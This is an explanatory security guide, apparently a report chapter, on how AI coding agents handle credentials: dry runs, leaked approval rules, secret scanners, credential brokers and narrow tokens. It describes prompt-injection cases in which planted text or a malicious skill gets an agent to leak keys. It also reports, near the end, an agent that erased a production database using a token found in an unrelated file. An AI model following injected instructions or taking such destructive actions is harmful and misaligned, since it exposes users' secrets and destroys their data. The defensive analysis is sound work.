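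Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, has a similar option. Developers write a configuration describing the servers, databases and other resources they want, and Terraform makes the changes needed to match it. It keeps a record, called the *state*, of the resources it manages. Before previewing a change, it normally updates this record by querying the real systems. The option `-refresh=false` skips the update and relies on the saved state.

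HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the `-refresh=false` option makes Terraform ignore changes made outside Terraform, so the preview may be incomplete or wrong. HashiCorp also says the option reduces the number of requests to remote systems, but doesn't say it eliminates them.

If a colleague pointed "staging" at a copy of the production database this morning, last night's snapshot would still contain the old address and nothing in it would show the change. The shop could set the check to ignore snapshots older than about a day. Snapshots work better for facts that rarely change, such as addresses, than for the number of orders. They don't need to include the orders themselves, which would put customers' details in another file.

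### What a dry run gains by logging in

The command `terraform validate` checks a Terraform configuration for broken syntax, settings that don't exist and values of the wrong type. It doesn't contact the systems the configuration describes, and HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* describes it as safe to run automatically, for example whenever somebody saves a file. It needs the relevant plugins installed first. This may require a download, but a developer can do it without connecting to wherever Terraform keeps its state.

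The command `terraform plan` also reads the real systems, compares them with the configuration and lists the changes it would make. Suppose an agent edits one line to rename the shop's database. The edit is valid, so `terraform validate` accepts it. But some systems can't rename an existing database, so Terraform would have to destroy it and create an empty one. The plan would show this because `terraform plan` compares the edited configuration with the existing database.

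Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of computers, has a similar pair of options for `kubectl apply`, the command developers use to submit changes. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl apply*, `--dry-run=client` prints the object that the command would send, without sending it. With `--dry-run=server`, the command submits the request, and the server processes it without saving the result.

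| Command | Does it log in? | Problems it can find | Can the output contain secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `terraform validate` | No | Bad syntax, unknown settings, wrong types | Perhaps, because error messages can quote the configuration |
| `terraform plan` | Yes, to read | The same, plus unwanted changes to existing resources | Yes, and a saved plan stores them unencrypted |
| `kubectl apply --dry-run=client` | Often, despite the name | Files that don't describe a usable object | Yes, if the submitted file does |
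| `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` | Yes, with permission to make the change | The same, plus conflicts, broken cluster rules and missing permissions | Yes, if the resulting object does |

The client option needs access to the cluster, though it is easy to mistake for an offline check. In *kubectl apply --dry-run=client attempts to connect to the server*, a 2024 GitHub bug report, a user describes a system that checks proposed changes before anyone has approved them. The system had no cluster credentials, for security reasons, and the command failed after asking for connection details. A reply confirmed that the need for access was known. The user asked how else to validate changes without giving credentials to unapproved code, and the only answer was that the request belonged elsewhere.

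The server option finds more because the request goes through nearly every step that a real one would. The server fills in default values, merges the change with the existing object and runs the cluster's *admission controllers*, which are programs that can alter or reject a request. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for this feature, also requires a dry run to return the same errors as a real request when somebody tries to create an object that already exists or update one that doesn't.

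Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a server dry run as for the change itself, so a credential that can preview a deletion can also carry it out. Terraform's plan only reads the systems it describes, so in principle a read-only credential is enough, apart from the lock that Terraform takes on its own state. This makes a plan safer to run where an agent can reach the credential, but a successful plan doesn't show whether the credential permits the change.

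Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run has no side effects, but that guarantee depends partly on code that other people write. An admission controller might record each request or count it against a quota. Kubernetes' developers had to make the built-in controllers recognize dry runs. Organizations can add their own controllers, but must declare whether these have side effects. The server refuses a dry run that would trigger a controller with declared side effects. If a controller is wrongly declared to have none, the dry run could change something.

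A dry run also misses whatever happens after the server saves a change. When someone deletes an object in Kubernetes, the server marks it for deletion, and other programs may then clean up whatever belongs to it. A dry run never saves the mark, so those programs do nothing, and the preview doesn't show what they would have removed.

Previews can also leak secrets. HashiCorp warns that a saved Terraform plan contains sensitive values in plain text, including those that Terraform hides on the screen because a developer marked them as sensitive. To keep a value out of saved files, the developer has to define it as *ephemeral*, according to HashiCorp's *sensitive data*. The output of a server dry run can include values that were already on the server and that the agent had never seen. If the harness returns this output to the model, it can expose secrets to the agent.

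However, Terraform can later execute a saved plan, so a person who reviewed it knows which changes Terraform will attempt. ShellPlan does something similar for shell commands. If a plan wasn't saved, the actual changes may differ from those reviewed, because the systems can change in the meantime.

### Fake credentials in tests

Developers can also run a tool with a fake credential. This executes the tool's code, so it isn't a static check, and it makes more sense as a test before deployment than as a step before each call.

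The shop could test `delete_orders` against a stand-in server that accepts an invented token and records the requests it receives. This would show whether the tool sends the right query to the right address, attaches the token correctly and handles errors. A mistake during the test would not delete any customer's order, and the invented token would be useless to anyone who found it in a log.

Sending the invented token to the real server would show much less. The server should reject the token before processing the query, so the test would cover only how the tool handles a failed login.

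Neither test can show what the real token permits. The stand-in server enforces whatever permissions the developer gave it. A developer who believes that the shop's token works only on staging would probably build a stand-in that rejects it for production, and the test would pass even though the real server would accept the token. To learn what the token permits, the shop has to consult the system that issued it or present it to the real server. A dry run against production would present the token with little risk, provided that the server, like Kubernetes, checks permissions as strictly for a dry run as for a real request. If the server accepted the request, the shop would know that the token's scope is too wide.

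The tests should also run on a machine without live credentials. Some programs look for another credential when the first one fails, so a test meant to use a fake token could delete real orders.

### The methods applied to `delete_orders`

The shop's tool has no dry run yet, so somebody would have to add one. A local version could print the query and the database address without connecting. A version that logs in could count the matching orders. It should use the same condition as the real deletion, because two separately written queries can become different over time, and the preview would then count different orders from the ones the tool deletes. The dry-run argument also has to appear in the tool's schema, or validation will reject the call.

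| Method | Access needed | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | None | That deletion is permanent, if the developer says so | Anything the developer left out |
| Tool's code | The code | No limit to test orders, one token for both environments | How many orders match |
| Emulation | A language model | Ways the call might go wrong | Facts about this database |
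| Snapshot | A saved file | Where "staging" pointed last night | Changes since then |
| Local dry run | The tool and its settings | The exact query and its destination | Whether the server would accept it |
| Dry run with login | A live credential | How many orders would go, and whether the token permits it | What other programs do after a real deletion |
| Test with a fake token | A stand-in server | Whether the tool builds the right request | What the real token permits |

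## How do credentials leak from agents and from the tools that check them?

A check can leak a credential without ever logging in, simply by keeping a copy of a command that contains one. Suppose a developer asks the agent how many orders are in staging. The agent finds the database password in a settings file and proposes:

`PGPASSWORD=bluebird7 psql -h staging-db -c "SELECT count(*) FROM orders"`

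The program `psql` sends queries to a PostgreSQL database and reads the password from the variable `PGPASSWORD`. This query only counts rows, so most people would approve it without much thought.

If the model runs on a provider's servers, the password left the developer's machine when the harness sent the model the settings file. Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis tools, describes a researcher who planted an API key and a database password in a project's `.env` file. xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, later sent out both unredacted. Checking the command then creates more copies of the password.

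### Five copies of one password

| Copy | Who could read it | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Anyone who sees the screen, or the team's chat channel if approvals go there | Mask the password on display |
| Saved rule | Anyone who gets the project folder | Save a pattern, or keep the password out of the command |
| Audit log | Operators, the company that hosts the logs, anyone with a backup | Redact before storing |
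| Request to a remote model judge | The company that runs the judge | Redact before sending, or run the judge locally |
| Error report | The model, and the tool's developers if reports go to them | Redact the output as well as the command |

*Redaction* means replacing a secret with a placeholder, such as `[staging database password]`. A check rarely needs the password itself, but its result may depend on which system the password opens, so a placeholder that names the system is more useful than a row of asterisks.

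Masking credentials in the approval prompt can hide a command from the user who is approving it. In a shell command, the text after `PGPASSWORD=` can itself contain a command, which the shell runs first. The harness should therefore mask only plain values and show anything the shell would interpret.

Logging tools need to redact credentials before writing anything to disk. In a hash-linked log like the one Aegis keeps, nobody can remove a password later without breaking the chain. If investigators need to know whether two calls used the same password, the log can store a hash of the password made with a secret key kept elsewhere. An ordinary hash would be unsafe for a password like `bluebird7`, because anyone with the log could hash a list of likely passwords and look for a match.

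A remote judge receives whatever the harness sends it. Claude Code's judge reads the agent's tool calls, so it would receive this command, including the password. Anthropic already runs the agent's model, so its judge probably creates another copy of the password without exposing it to a new company. Using another company's judge would expose the password to that company too. A local judge avoids sending the password to a remote judge, but a model small enough to run on a laptop will probably make more mistakes. The shop can keep the better remote judge by redacting the command first, if the redaction finds the password.

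Credentials can leak through error reports, which are easy to forget because they appear only when something fails. If `psql` can't connect, the harness may return the command, including any password in it, along with the error message. Some tools also send crash reports to their developers. A harness that redacts only successful calls would miss both.

### What "don't ask again" saved

The saved rule has caused the best-documented leak of this kind. Here, "Yes, and don't ask again" could add this rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder:

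```json
{ "permissions": { "allow": [
    "Bash(PGPASSWORD=bluebird7 psql -h staging-db -c \"SELECT count(*) FROM orders\")"
] } }
```

Sometimes the prompt offers a pattern instead, and then the rule may contain no secret. Menow's *Claude Code* points out that the file is unencrypted, readable text, and that "local" in its name refers only to where it should stay.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories (online project folders) for this file from 1 to 3 November 2026. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of those copies, 1,122 (1.1%) contained secrets, with 1,379 distinct secrets in total. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords. Others included 43 logins for public servers, some with full administrative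 rights, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud.

Apiiro then widened the search to include saved conversations with agents, older versions of the file, and a settings file that teams share on purpose. That brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

Apiiro identified secrets by their format and context and did not try to log in with them, so some may have been expired or fake. One organization it contacted confirmed that its key had worked. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organizations were affected. One file contained the owner's password for a medical-records database. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two of Anthropic's current models and attributed it to Claude Code, the harness, rather than to either model.

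### How a local file became public

When Claude Code first creates this file in a project, it tries to keep the file private by adding its name to the developer's personal list of files that Git should ignore. Git is the tool that records and shares changes to code.

That list stays on one computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, citing Apiiro's findings, reports that it doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that becomes a Git repository later, or a file that Git already tracks. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories where the current file exposed a secret, Claude was named as co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the file. The co-author label doesn't show whether the agent or the developer chose to include the file.

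Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that "historically Claude Code has not done secret scrubbing" and that the team was looking at ways to prevent the leaks. According to iTnews, the ideas included basic secret scanning and having auto mode catch such commands. Cherny agreed with a reader that auto mode could lead to the same exposure. He also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them, since Claude Code excludes such files when it creates them.

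GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, published evidence against that explanation a few days later. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found that every secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, so people probably didn't type the rules themselves. The evidence doesn't show how each file got past the exclusion, but the gaps that Apiiro listed would be enough to let them through.

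GitGuardian also counted the credentials in everything uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files since removed, and found 31,088 distinct ones in 23,276 projects. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why. Auto mode may have contributed, since it became the default for many users in August and gives them fewer prompts to answer, but nobody seems to have tested this.

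The file also spreads outside Git. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera, a security firm, found the file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Of those 428 files, 33 contained credentials, about one in 13. GitGuardian found 613 more secrets in public images on Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run software. One access token appeared in 559 versions of a single image. Deleting the file from the original project does not remove these copies.

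### Cleaning up, and saving less

Apiiro advises first replacing every credential the file has ever held, because deleting the file leaves the old values in Git's history and in other people's copies. Developers can then add the file to the project's own `.gitignore`, a list of files for Git to ignore that is shared with the project.

A server can enforce the exclusion for everyone. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives a rule that rejects any upload adding a file with this name. The rule checks the file's name, not its contents, so it blocks a password like `bluebird7` as well as a long key. But it checks only newly added files, so new secrets can still get into a file that is already in the project. If the rule is set for a whole group of projects, it applies only to projects created afterwards, unless someone also sets it on the older ones.

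Claude Code could keep the secret out of the file by saving a pattern that allows any `psql` command, but that would also permit commands that delete orders. UpGuard, another security company, found a similarly broad rule in 21.3% of the permission files it examined. The rule allowed any use of `curl`, a program that sends and receives data over the web. An agent with that permission could upload a secret to a stranger's server without asking the user first.

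The developer could instead set `PGPASSWORD` before starting the agent. The agent would then propose the same `psql` command without the password, and Claude Code could save that exact command safely. This seems like the best simple option, because the saved rule covers only that command. However, the agent and other programs that the harness starts can still read the variable.

### What a secret scanner looks for

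A *secret scanner* searches text for credentials, usually by looking for known formats and random-looking strings. Many providers start their keys with a recognizable prefix, such as `AKIA` for one kind of Amazon key or `ghp_` for one kind of GitHub token. Matching these prefixes works offline and produces few false positives, because ordinary text rarely contains them.

For keys without a known format, a scanner can measure how evenly a string uses its characters. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

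`H = −Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)`

Here, *p(c)* is the share of the string made up of the character *c*, and the sum runs over every different character. A long random key usually scores above 4 if it mixes letters and digits. The password `bluebird7` scores about 2.9. A nine-character string can score at most about 3.2, which happens when all nine characters are different. A scanner that flags strings above 3.5 would therefore miss every nine-character password, even a random one. Lowering the threshold would flag a lot of ordinary text. Even at 3.5, the scanner would flag many Git commit identifiers, which are long and look random but aren't secret.

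This explains much of what happened when Apiiro ran two popular scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files:

| Scanner | Files flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 564 | 50% |
| TruffleHog | 643 | 57% |
| At least one of them | 907 | 81% |
| Neither | 215 | 19% |

The two scanners agreed on only 300 files, so running both is worthwhile. The passwords they missed were often ordinary words typed after `PGPASSWORD=` or after another program's password option. A scanner that looks only for key formats and random strings misses these words, which a person would recognize as passwords from their position in the command.

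These percentages depend on Apiiro's judgement of what counted as a secret. Secrets that Apiiro missed aren't in the total, so the scanners may have missed more than 19% of the affected files. If Apiiro mistook some harmless values for secrets, the scanners did better than the table suggests. A flagged file may also contain a second secret that the scanner overlooked.

A harness is better placed to catch a password than a scanner that finds the file later, because it has the command before saving it and may already have parsed it for other checks. It could redact whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=`, whether or not the value looks random. It would still need to know each program's password options, including those of the shop's own `shopctl`, and it would sometimes redact a harmless value. That matters little in a log, but a redacted saved rule would no longer match the command, so the harness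 would have to ask for approval again next time.

### Testing whether a key still works

Some scanners, including TruffleHog, can also send a key they find to the service that issued it, usually in a harmless request such as one asking which account the key belongs to. This uses a live credential, so the check is no longer offline.

Testing whether credentials work gives a team a shorter list of urgent problems. GitGuardian reported that 5,343 of its 31,088 credentials, or about 17%, worked when it detected them. A team with hundreds of findings would want to start with the working ones. The rest aren't all harmless, because a working credential can fail the test. For example, its database may be reachable only from inside the company's network, where a thief may already be.

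The test carries some risk:

- **It sends the secret out again.** If the scanner misidentifies the provider, the key goes to the wrong company.
- **It logs in.** The attempt may set off an alarm or lock the account, and if the key belongs to someone else, the scanner's operator may have no right to use it.
- **It may connect to an address from the file.** For a database password, the scanner has to get the server's address from the same text. Someone could plant a fake password next to an address they control and learn who is scanning.

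Attackers can use the same tools. In September 2025, Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected npm packages, ran TruffleHog on its victims' files to find credentials, according to iTnews.

If one of the shop's own keys leaks, replacing it is safer than testing whether it still works, and a working key would need to be replaced anyway. Testing makes more sense when there are too many findings to handle at once. The tests should then run on a separate machine with no access to the agent, and only against known providers.

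### Debug output that goes back to the model

A skill is an add-on that combines written instructions for an agent with scripts it can run. The instructions might explain how to read a calendar, while a script logs in to the calendar service. The script often runs with the same permissions as the user's own programs, including access to any keys the user has stored.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a random tenth of the skills on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. It combined static analysis, which can examine thousands of skills with little computation, with sandbox runs, which show whether a suspected leak really happens.

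| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Mentioned credentials in text or code | 8,679 |
| Looked suspicious to the static analysis | 3,156 |
| Showed signs of a leak in the sandbox | 1,427 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 520 |

In the written instructions, the static analysis kept mentions of a credential in the same few sentences as a verb such as "send" or "log". It also kept phrases typical of prompt injection or of tricking a user into revealing a key. For the code, it parsed each file and kept cases where a credential was passed to a function that prints text, writes a file or sends data over a network. It would keep `print(token)`, for example, but not a line that only read the token into memory.

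Chen and colleagues then ran each of the 3,156 suspicious skills with Claude Code in an isolated container. They put fake credentials where a real user would keep them, each with a marker unique to that skill. If a marker turned up in the network traffic, an unexpected file or the printed output, they knew which skill had leaked it.

Each skill received an ordinary request three times. In three more runs, the material it read contained an instruction to reveal the key. The reviewers examined a skill if it disclosed the key in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attack run. They compared its behaviour with its documentation, because sending a calendar key to the calendar service isn't a leak. They cleared 907 skills and classed 437 as careless and 83 as malicious. One malicious skill, advertised as a weather forecast tool, sent the user's credential file to an attacker.

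The careless skills contained 1,371 separate problems:

| Careless practice | Problems | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing credentials in debug messages or other output | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 |
| Writing credentials into the code, documentation or settings | 249 (18.2%) | 107 |
| Passing credentials in command arguments or web addresses | 110 (8.0%) | 77 |
| Leaving credentials in temporary files or command histories | 5 (0.4%) | 5 |

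Developers often print values to check that their code works, and on their own machine the text usually goes only to their screen. When an agent runs the script, the harness adds the script's output to the model's conversation. One skill for Google's office software printed two login tokens, which would then reach the model's provider and any saved transcript. An attacker could later use prompt injection to ask the model to repeat them.

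A harness can reduce this risk by redacting credentials from a tool's output before the model sees it. Unlike an ordinary secret scanner, the harness can look for the exact credentials it gave the tool. That would catch even `bluebird7`, but not a new token that the tool obtained while running or a credential that the script had encoded differently.

### How far the skills study can be trusted

Only about one in six of the skills that the static analysis flagged were confirmed to leak credentials. That rate is too low to justify blocking skills based on static analysis alone, but reasonable for choosing which skills to run in a sandbox.

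The 520 affected skills are 3.1% of the sample, and the true share could be higher. Chen and colleagues never ran the 8,343 skills that didn't match their keywords. And because a fake key fails at login, a skill that leaked only after a successful login could have looked safe. A random sample also includes many skills that few people use, so 3.1% doesn't measure the risk to a typical user.

Some of the paper's broader claims seem too strong. It describes 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal execution, but by its own count 237 leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs and needed a planted instruction to leak reliably. It also reports that 76.3% of the cases could be found only by reading the instructions and code together, but its static analysis flagged 2,847 of the 3,156 suspicious skills from their code alone, and a simple search for print statements containing tokens would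 presumably find many of the 1,007 debug problems.

Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the development history of 72% of the cases with credentials written into the skill, and they suggest that AI coding tools spread this habit. People who publish skills for agents probably use agents to write them, so this explanation is hard to judge without knowing how many of the other skills had AI help.

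GitGuardian reported that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of commits by humans alone, according to TFiR's *AI Code Is Leaking 29M Secrets*. GitGuardian also counted more than 24,000 secrets in MCP configuration files. Radware's *The New .env* examined the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session, and found that a person had typed in the key in more than 80% of cases. Both companies sell security products. Their figures are compatible, because a developer setting up an agent has a new reason to paste a working key into a file.

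Developers removed most of the credentials written into skills after Chen and colleagues reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. As with the saved approvals, only replacing a credential makes its leaked copies useless.

### When the checker holds the key

Teams often run an agent automatically when somebody proposes a code change or reports a problem. The agent can review the change before a person does. It usually needs a key to call the model and a token to post comments, and the same automated job may hold other credentials for building and publishing the software.

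On a public project, much of what the agent reads comes from strangers. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent in automated jobs, could expose a job's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub. The vulnerability arose because the agent read text that anyone could write while running in a job that held secrets for other reasons. The finding doesn't show that anyone stole credentials this way.

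The shop could split the work into two jobs. The first would read the proposed change and write a review, with only the credential it needs to call the model. The second would hold the token, accept only the text of the review and post it. An attacker could still influence the review, but the job that reads the attacker's text would have no publishing key or database password to reveal. A credential broker could keep the model key from the agent as well.

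## How can an agent act without holding the credential?

The shop can keep the token from the agent by using a *credential broker*, a trusted component that holds the credential and adds it to outgoing requests. The agent refers to the credential only by a name, such as `shop-staging`, which would be useless to a thief.

Suppose the shop adds an argument for this name, `connection`, to `delete_orders`. A deletion then works like this:

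1. The agent proposes a call that names the connection `shop-staging`.
2. The harness checks the call. If the verdict is allow, the tool prepares a request without a token and passes it to the broker.
3. The broker looks up `shop-staging` in its own records, which contain the token and the address that may receive it.
4. The broker compares that address with the request's destination and refuses the request if they differ.
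5. If they match, the broker adds the token and sends the request.
6. The broker passes the server's reply back to the tool.

Without step 4, an agent tricked by a prompt injection could name the connection, address the request to an attacker's server, and have the broker send the token there. The broker also has to repeat the comparison if a server redirects the request to another address.

The broker must run somewhere the agent can't read. Daytona, which provides sandboxes for running code, instead passed an API credential to a process inside the sandbox, and the process kept it in memory (*Security Advisory*, 2026). By default, anyone with a shell in the sandbox had full administrative rights, so they could read the credential and impersonate the account's owner. Daytona fixed the problem on the day a researcher reported it.

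### What a static check sees

With the broker in place, the check receives this:

```json
{ "tool": "delete_orders",
  "arguments": { "connection": "shop-staging",
                 "environment": "staging",
                 "older_than_days": 90 } }
```

Here the check receives a connection name instead of the token, and that name can safely appear in the approval prompt, the saved rule and the log. If the agent had written the web request itself, the token would have been in the text.

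The check can also compare the credential's name with the rest of the call. For example, a simple rule could flag a call that combined `shop-production` with `environment="staging"` as suspicious. This wasn't possible when the tool's own code supplied the token, because nothing in the call showed which token it was.

But a connection's name doesn't guarantee what its token can access. Whoever set up `shop-staging` may have stored a token that also works on production, and the call would look the same. The shop could record each token's scope next to the connection name and give the check a copy, so the check could stay offline. This would help only as long as somebody kept the record correct.

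### Placeholders instead of names

Many programs won't start without a key, so some brokers let the agent hold a fake one. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, works this way. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy on the developer's computer intercepts each request leaving the sandbox, finds the matching credential and overwrites the login header with it. The agent doesn't name a connection, because the proxy chooses the credential based on the request.

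This protects only the copies of a key that the broker controls. OSTechNix explains that Docker shares the project folder with the sandbox by default, so an agent can still read a token left in a settings file there. Keys can also get in by other routes. In July 2026, Docker added SSH login for sandboxes (SSH is a standard protocol for opening a shell on another machine). These sessions copied variables such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` from the developer's computer into the sandbox. Docker (2026) turned off this copying by default five days later.

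### Sixteen probes of one broker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, they ran code inside the product's sandbox in two experiments, one connected to GitHub and the other to FRED, a source of economic data. They decided in advance what each of 16 probes should show, and every security outcome was as expected.

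| Question | Probes |
|---|---|
| Does the credential go only to the connection's own address? | 5 |
| Do unrelated services receive it? | 2 |
| Is it in the environment variables? | 2 |
| Is it in files where programs usually keep credentials? | 2 |
| Can the agent's code otherwise see it, for example in its own request? | 2 |
| Can the code get a different credential from the cloud provider? | 2 |
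| Does a request that needs a login succeed? | 1 |

GitHub treated the test request as coming from a logged-in user, although the code that sent it had supplied no credential. The team also checked for leaks by calling echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a credential. OpenAI's server, which was unrelated to either connection, replied that the login was missing.

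The FRED connection failed because FRED requires its key in the web address, but somebody had configured the vault to put it in a header. FRED returned a missing-key error, and no secret leaked. The failure doesn't lower the score of 16 out of 16 because Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether a connection worked.

It does weaken the FRED experiment, though. Finding no key at an echo service is stronger evidence when the broker is known to be sending that key somewhere, and FRED's reply doesn't show that the vault attached one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the GitHub experiment.

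Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen probes of one product, chosen by the product's makers, can't establish how often a broker fails. They didn't test redirects or an approved destination that an attacker had taken over, or verify how the vault stores its secrets. None of the probes they describe searched the memory of other programs, where Daytona's credential was. The study does show that an agent's code could use GitHub without finding the key in the usual places.

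A broker also creates a new target by collecting many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues note that in June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorized access to the secrets it stored for users' applications and advised users to replace their keys.

### Why broad connections stay dangerous

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without a broker, using their own judgement rather than measurements. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, so the maximum score is 25.

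| Threat | Without a broker | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong address | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connection | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
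| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

The broker greatly reduces threats that involve someone seeing the credential. It does little about an over-privileged connection, whose token permits more than the task needs, because the server still accepts everything the token permits. In the paper's words, "a valid token with write authority remains a valid token with write authority". An agent with access to the connection can use all of that authority without seeing the token. Security engineers have long called this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with broad authority acts on instructions from someone who shouldn't have that authority.

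A broker can reduce this problem if it also applies a policy to each request. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the destination, the operation and the user's rights outside the model, and requiring approval for deletions. The broker is a good place for such a policy because it receives the request that the tool built. If a tool's code turned a harmless-looking call into a deletion, a check on the call would miss it, but the broker could still block the request.

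### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that Docker's broker could skip most of the destination check. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, involved *kits*, which are packages that set up an agent and the services it uses. Third parties can publish kits.

IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, explains that Docker recorded the approved destinations when a developer accepted a kit. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, not whether the key was still going to an approved address. A malicious update to a kit could therefore send a real key elsewhere without a new prompt. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection, with no record that Docker had added a key.

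The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. It was present from version 0.43.0 until version 0.55.0 fixed it on 30 November 2026. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

The agent would never have held the key, and nothing would have needed to escape the sandbox. Probes like Corvic's could easily have missed the flaw because they tested a connection with an unchanging configuration, whereas Docker's check failed after an approved kit changed. A better test would approve a kit, change its destination and check whether the broker still sent the key.

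The new version enforces the approved destinations and treats an approval that lists no destination as missing. Docker had made a similar change a few weeks earlier for user-defined secrets. From version 0.51.0, the broker fills in such a secret only if the user has listed where it may go (Docker, 2026). Both changes make the broker withhold the credential when no destination is listed, which is the safer default.

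### A token that works only on staging

A narrower token limits the damage when everything before it fails. Suppose the agent confuses the two environments, and an outdated rule allows the call. The outcome then depends on the token:

```
call:  delete_orders(environment="production", older_than_days=90)

token for both environments:  the server deletes customers' orders
token for staging only:       the server refuses
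```

Even with the missed check, the production server rejects the staging-only token when the request arrives, and the shop just gets an error message. Nobody has to predict from the text what the call will do.

The token doesn't protect staging itself. A call that deleted every order older than one day would still succeed there. That may not matter much if staging holds only test data, but it would if a colleague had loaded the only copy of some customers' orders.

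The shop also has to consider which connections the agent can use, because the agent can do everything those connections permit together. If the broker offers the agent both `shop-staging` and `shop-production`, the narrow staging token does little to restrict it. For this task, the agent should get only `shop-staging`.

Kenney and colleagues summarize advice from OWASP, a security non-profit, to give tools the minimum scope and run them with the user's own permissions. Using the user's permissions prevents an agent from doing anything the user isn't allowed to do, but an administrator's agent could still do a great deal.

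Narrow permissions also seem to make a stolen key less attractive. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 software packages containing decoy keys. Bots used up the entire balance of the linked OpenAI and Anthropic accounts. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody tried to run a model with the restricted keys. The researchers concluded that the bots can tell restricted keys from unrestricted ones.

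Narrow tokens take work because somebody has to find out what each task needs, then create and keep track of more tokens. Some services don't offer permissions as narrow as the task. The agent will also be refused more often, which is a problem if it responds by looking for another token.

### Tokens that expire

A short-lived token stops working after a set time, perhaps five minutes or an hour. The broker can get one through *token exchange*. It sends a credential it already holds to the server that issues tokens and requests a new token limited to one system and a few operations. For the shop, the broker would request permission to delete orders on staging. If the server allowed this, it would return a short-lived token with only that permission. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, has an extension for token exchange.

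The broker's own credential is still powerful, but the broker sends it only to the issuing server. The token that reaches the orders server, and may end up in its logs, soon becomes useless.

How much a short-lived token helps depends on how quickly a thief uses it. In the first round of the Stony Brook experiment, bots first used the leaked Amazon keys after a median of 51 seconds and had used 93% of them within five minutes. A five-minute token would have expired too late in most of these cases. But a thief emptied one OpenAI account about a month after the last package went online, which an hour-long token would have prevented. Bots constantly watch the public registries that held these packages. A token in a private log would probably go unnoticed for much longer, so expiry should help more there.

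Token expiry does little to restrain the agent itself, because a destructive request takes only seconds and the broker has to keep getting new tokens during a long task.

### Replacing a credential

Some services offer only long-lived keys, which somebody has to *rotate* by issuing a new key and revoking the old one. Many organizations put this off. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*.

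If the shop's token leaked, the shop would need to:

1. find out which programs use the token, so that revoking it doesn't cause an outage;
2. issue a new token and store it in the broker;
3. revoke the old token;
4. search the logs for keys, accounts or permissions that somebody created with the old token.

The last step is easy to forget, but an attacker who used the token to create a second key may still have access after the shop revokes the token.

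The order may have to change in an emergency. In November 2026, Microsoft disclosed a case in which an attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret, and began taking data from a store of keys five minutes after starting the search. When a leaked token gives that much access, revoking it immediately and accepting a short outage is probably better than waiting for a complete list of the programs that use it.

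A broker makes rotation easier because the new token goes in one place. The agent still uses the name `shop-staging`, and saved approval rules still match because they never contained the token. Since August 2026, Docker's broker has also been able to get a secret by running a command or following a reference, and to refresh it, so developers don't have to paste in each new value.

### What would have stopped the PocketOS deletion?

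The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is a useful test of these measures. The agent used a token from an unrelated file to erase the volume that held the production database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls the token a root token, which has the broadest permissions.

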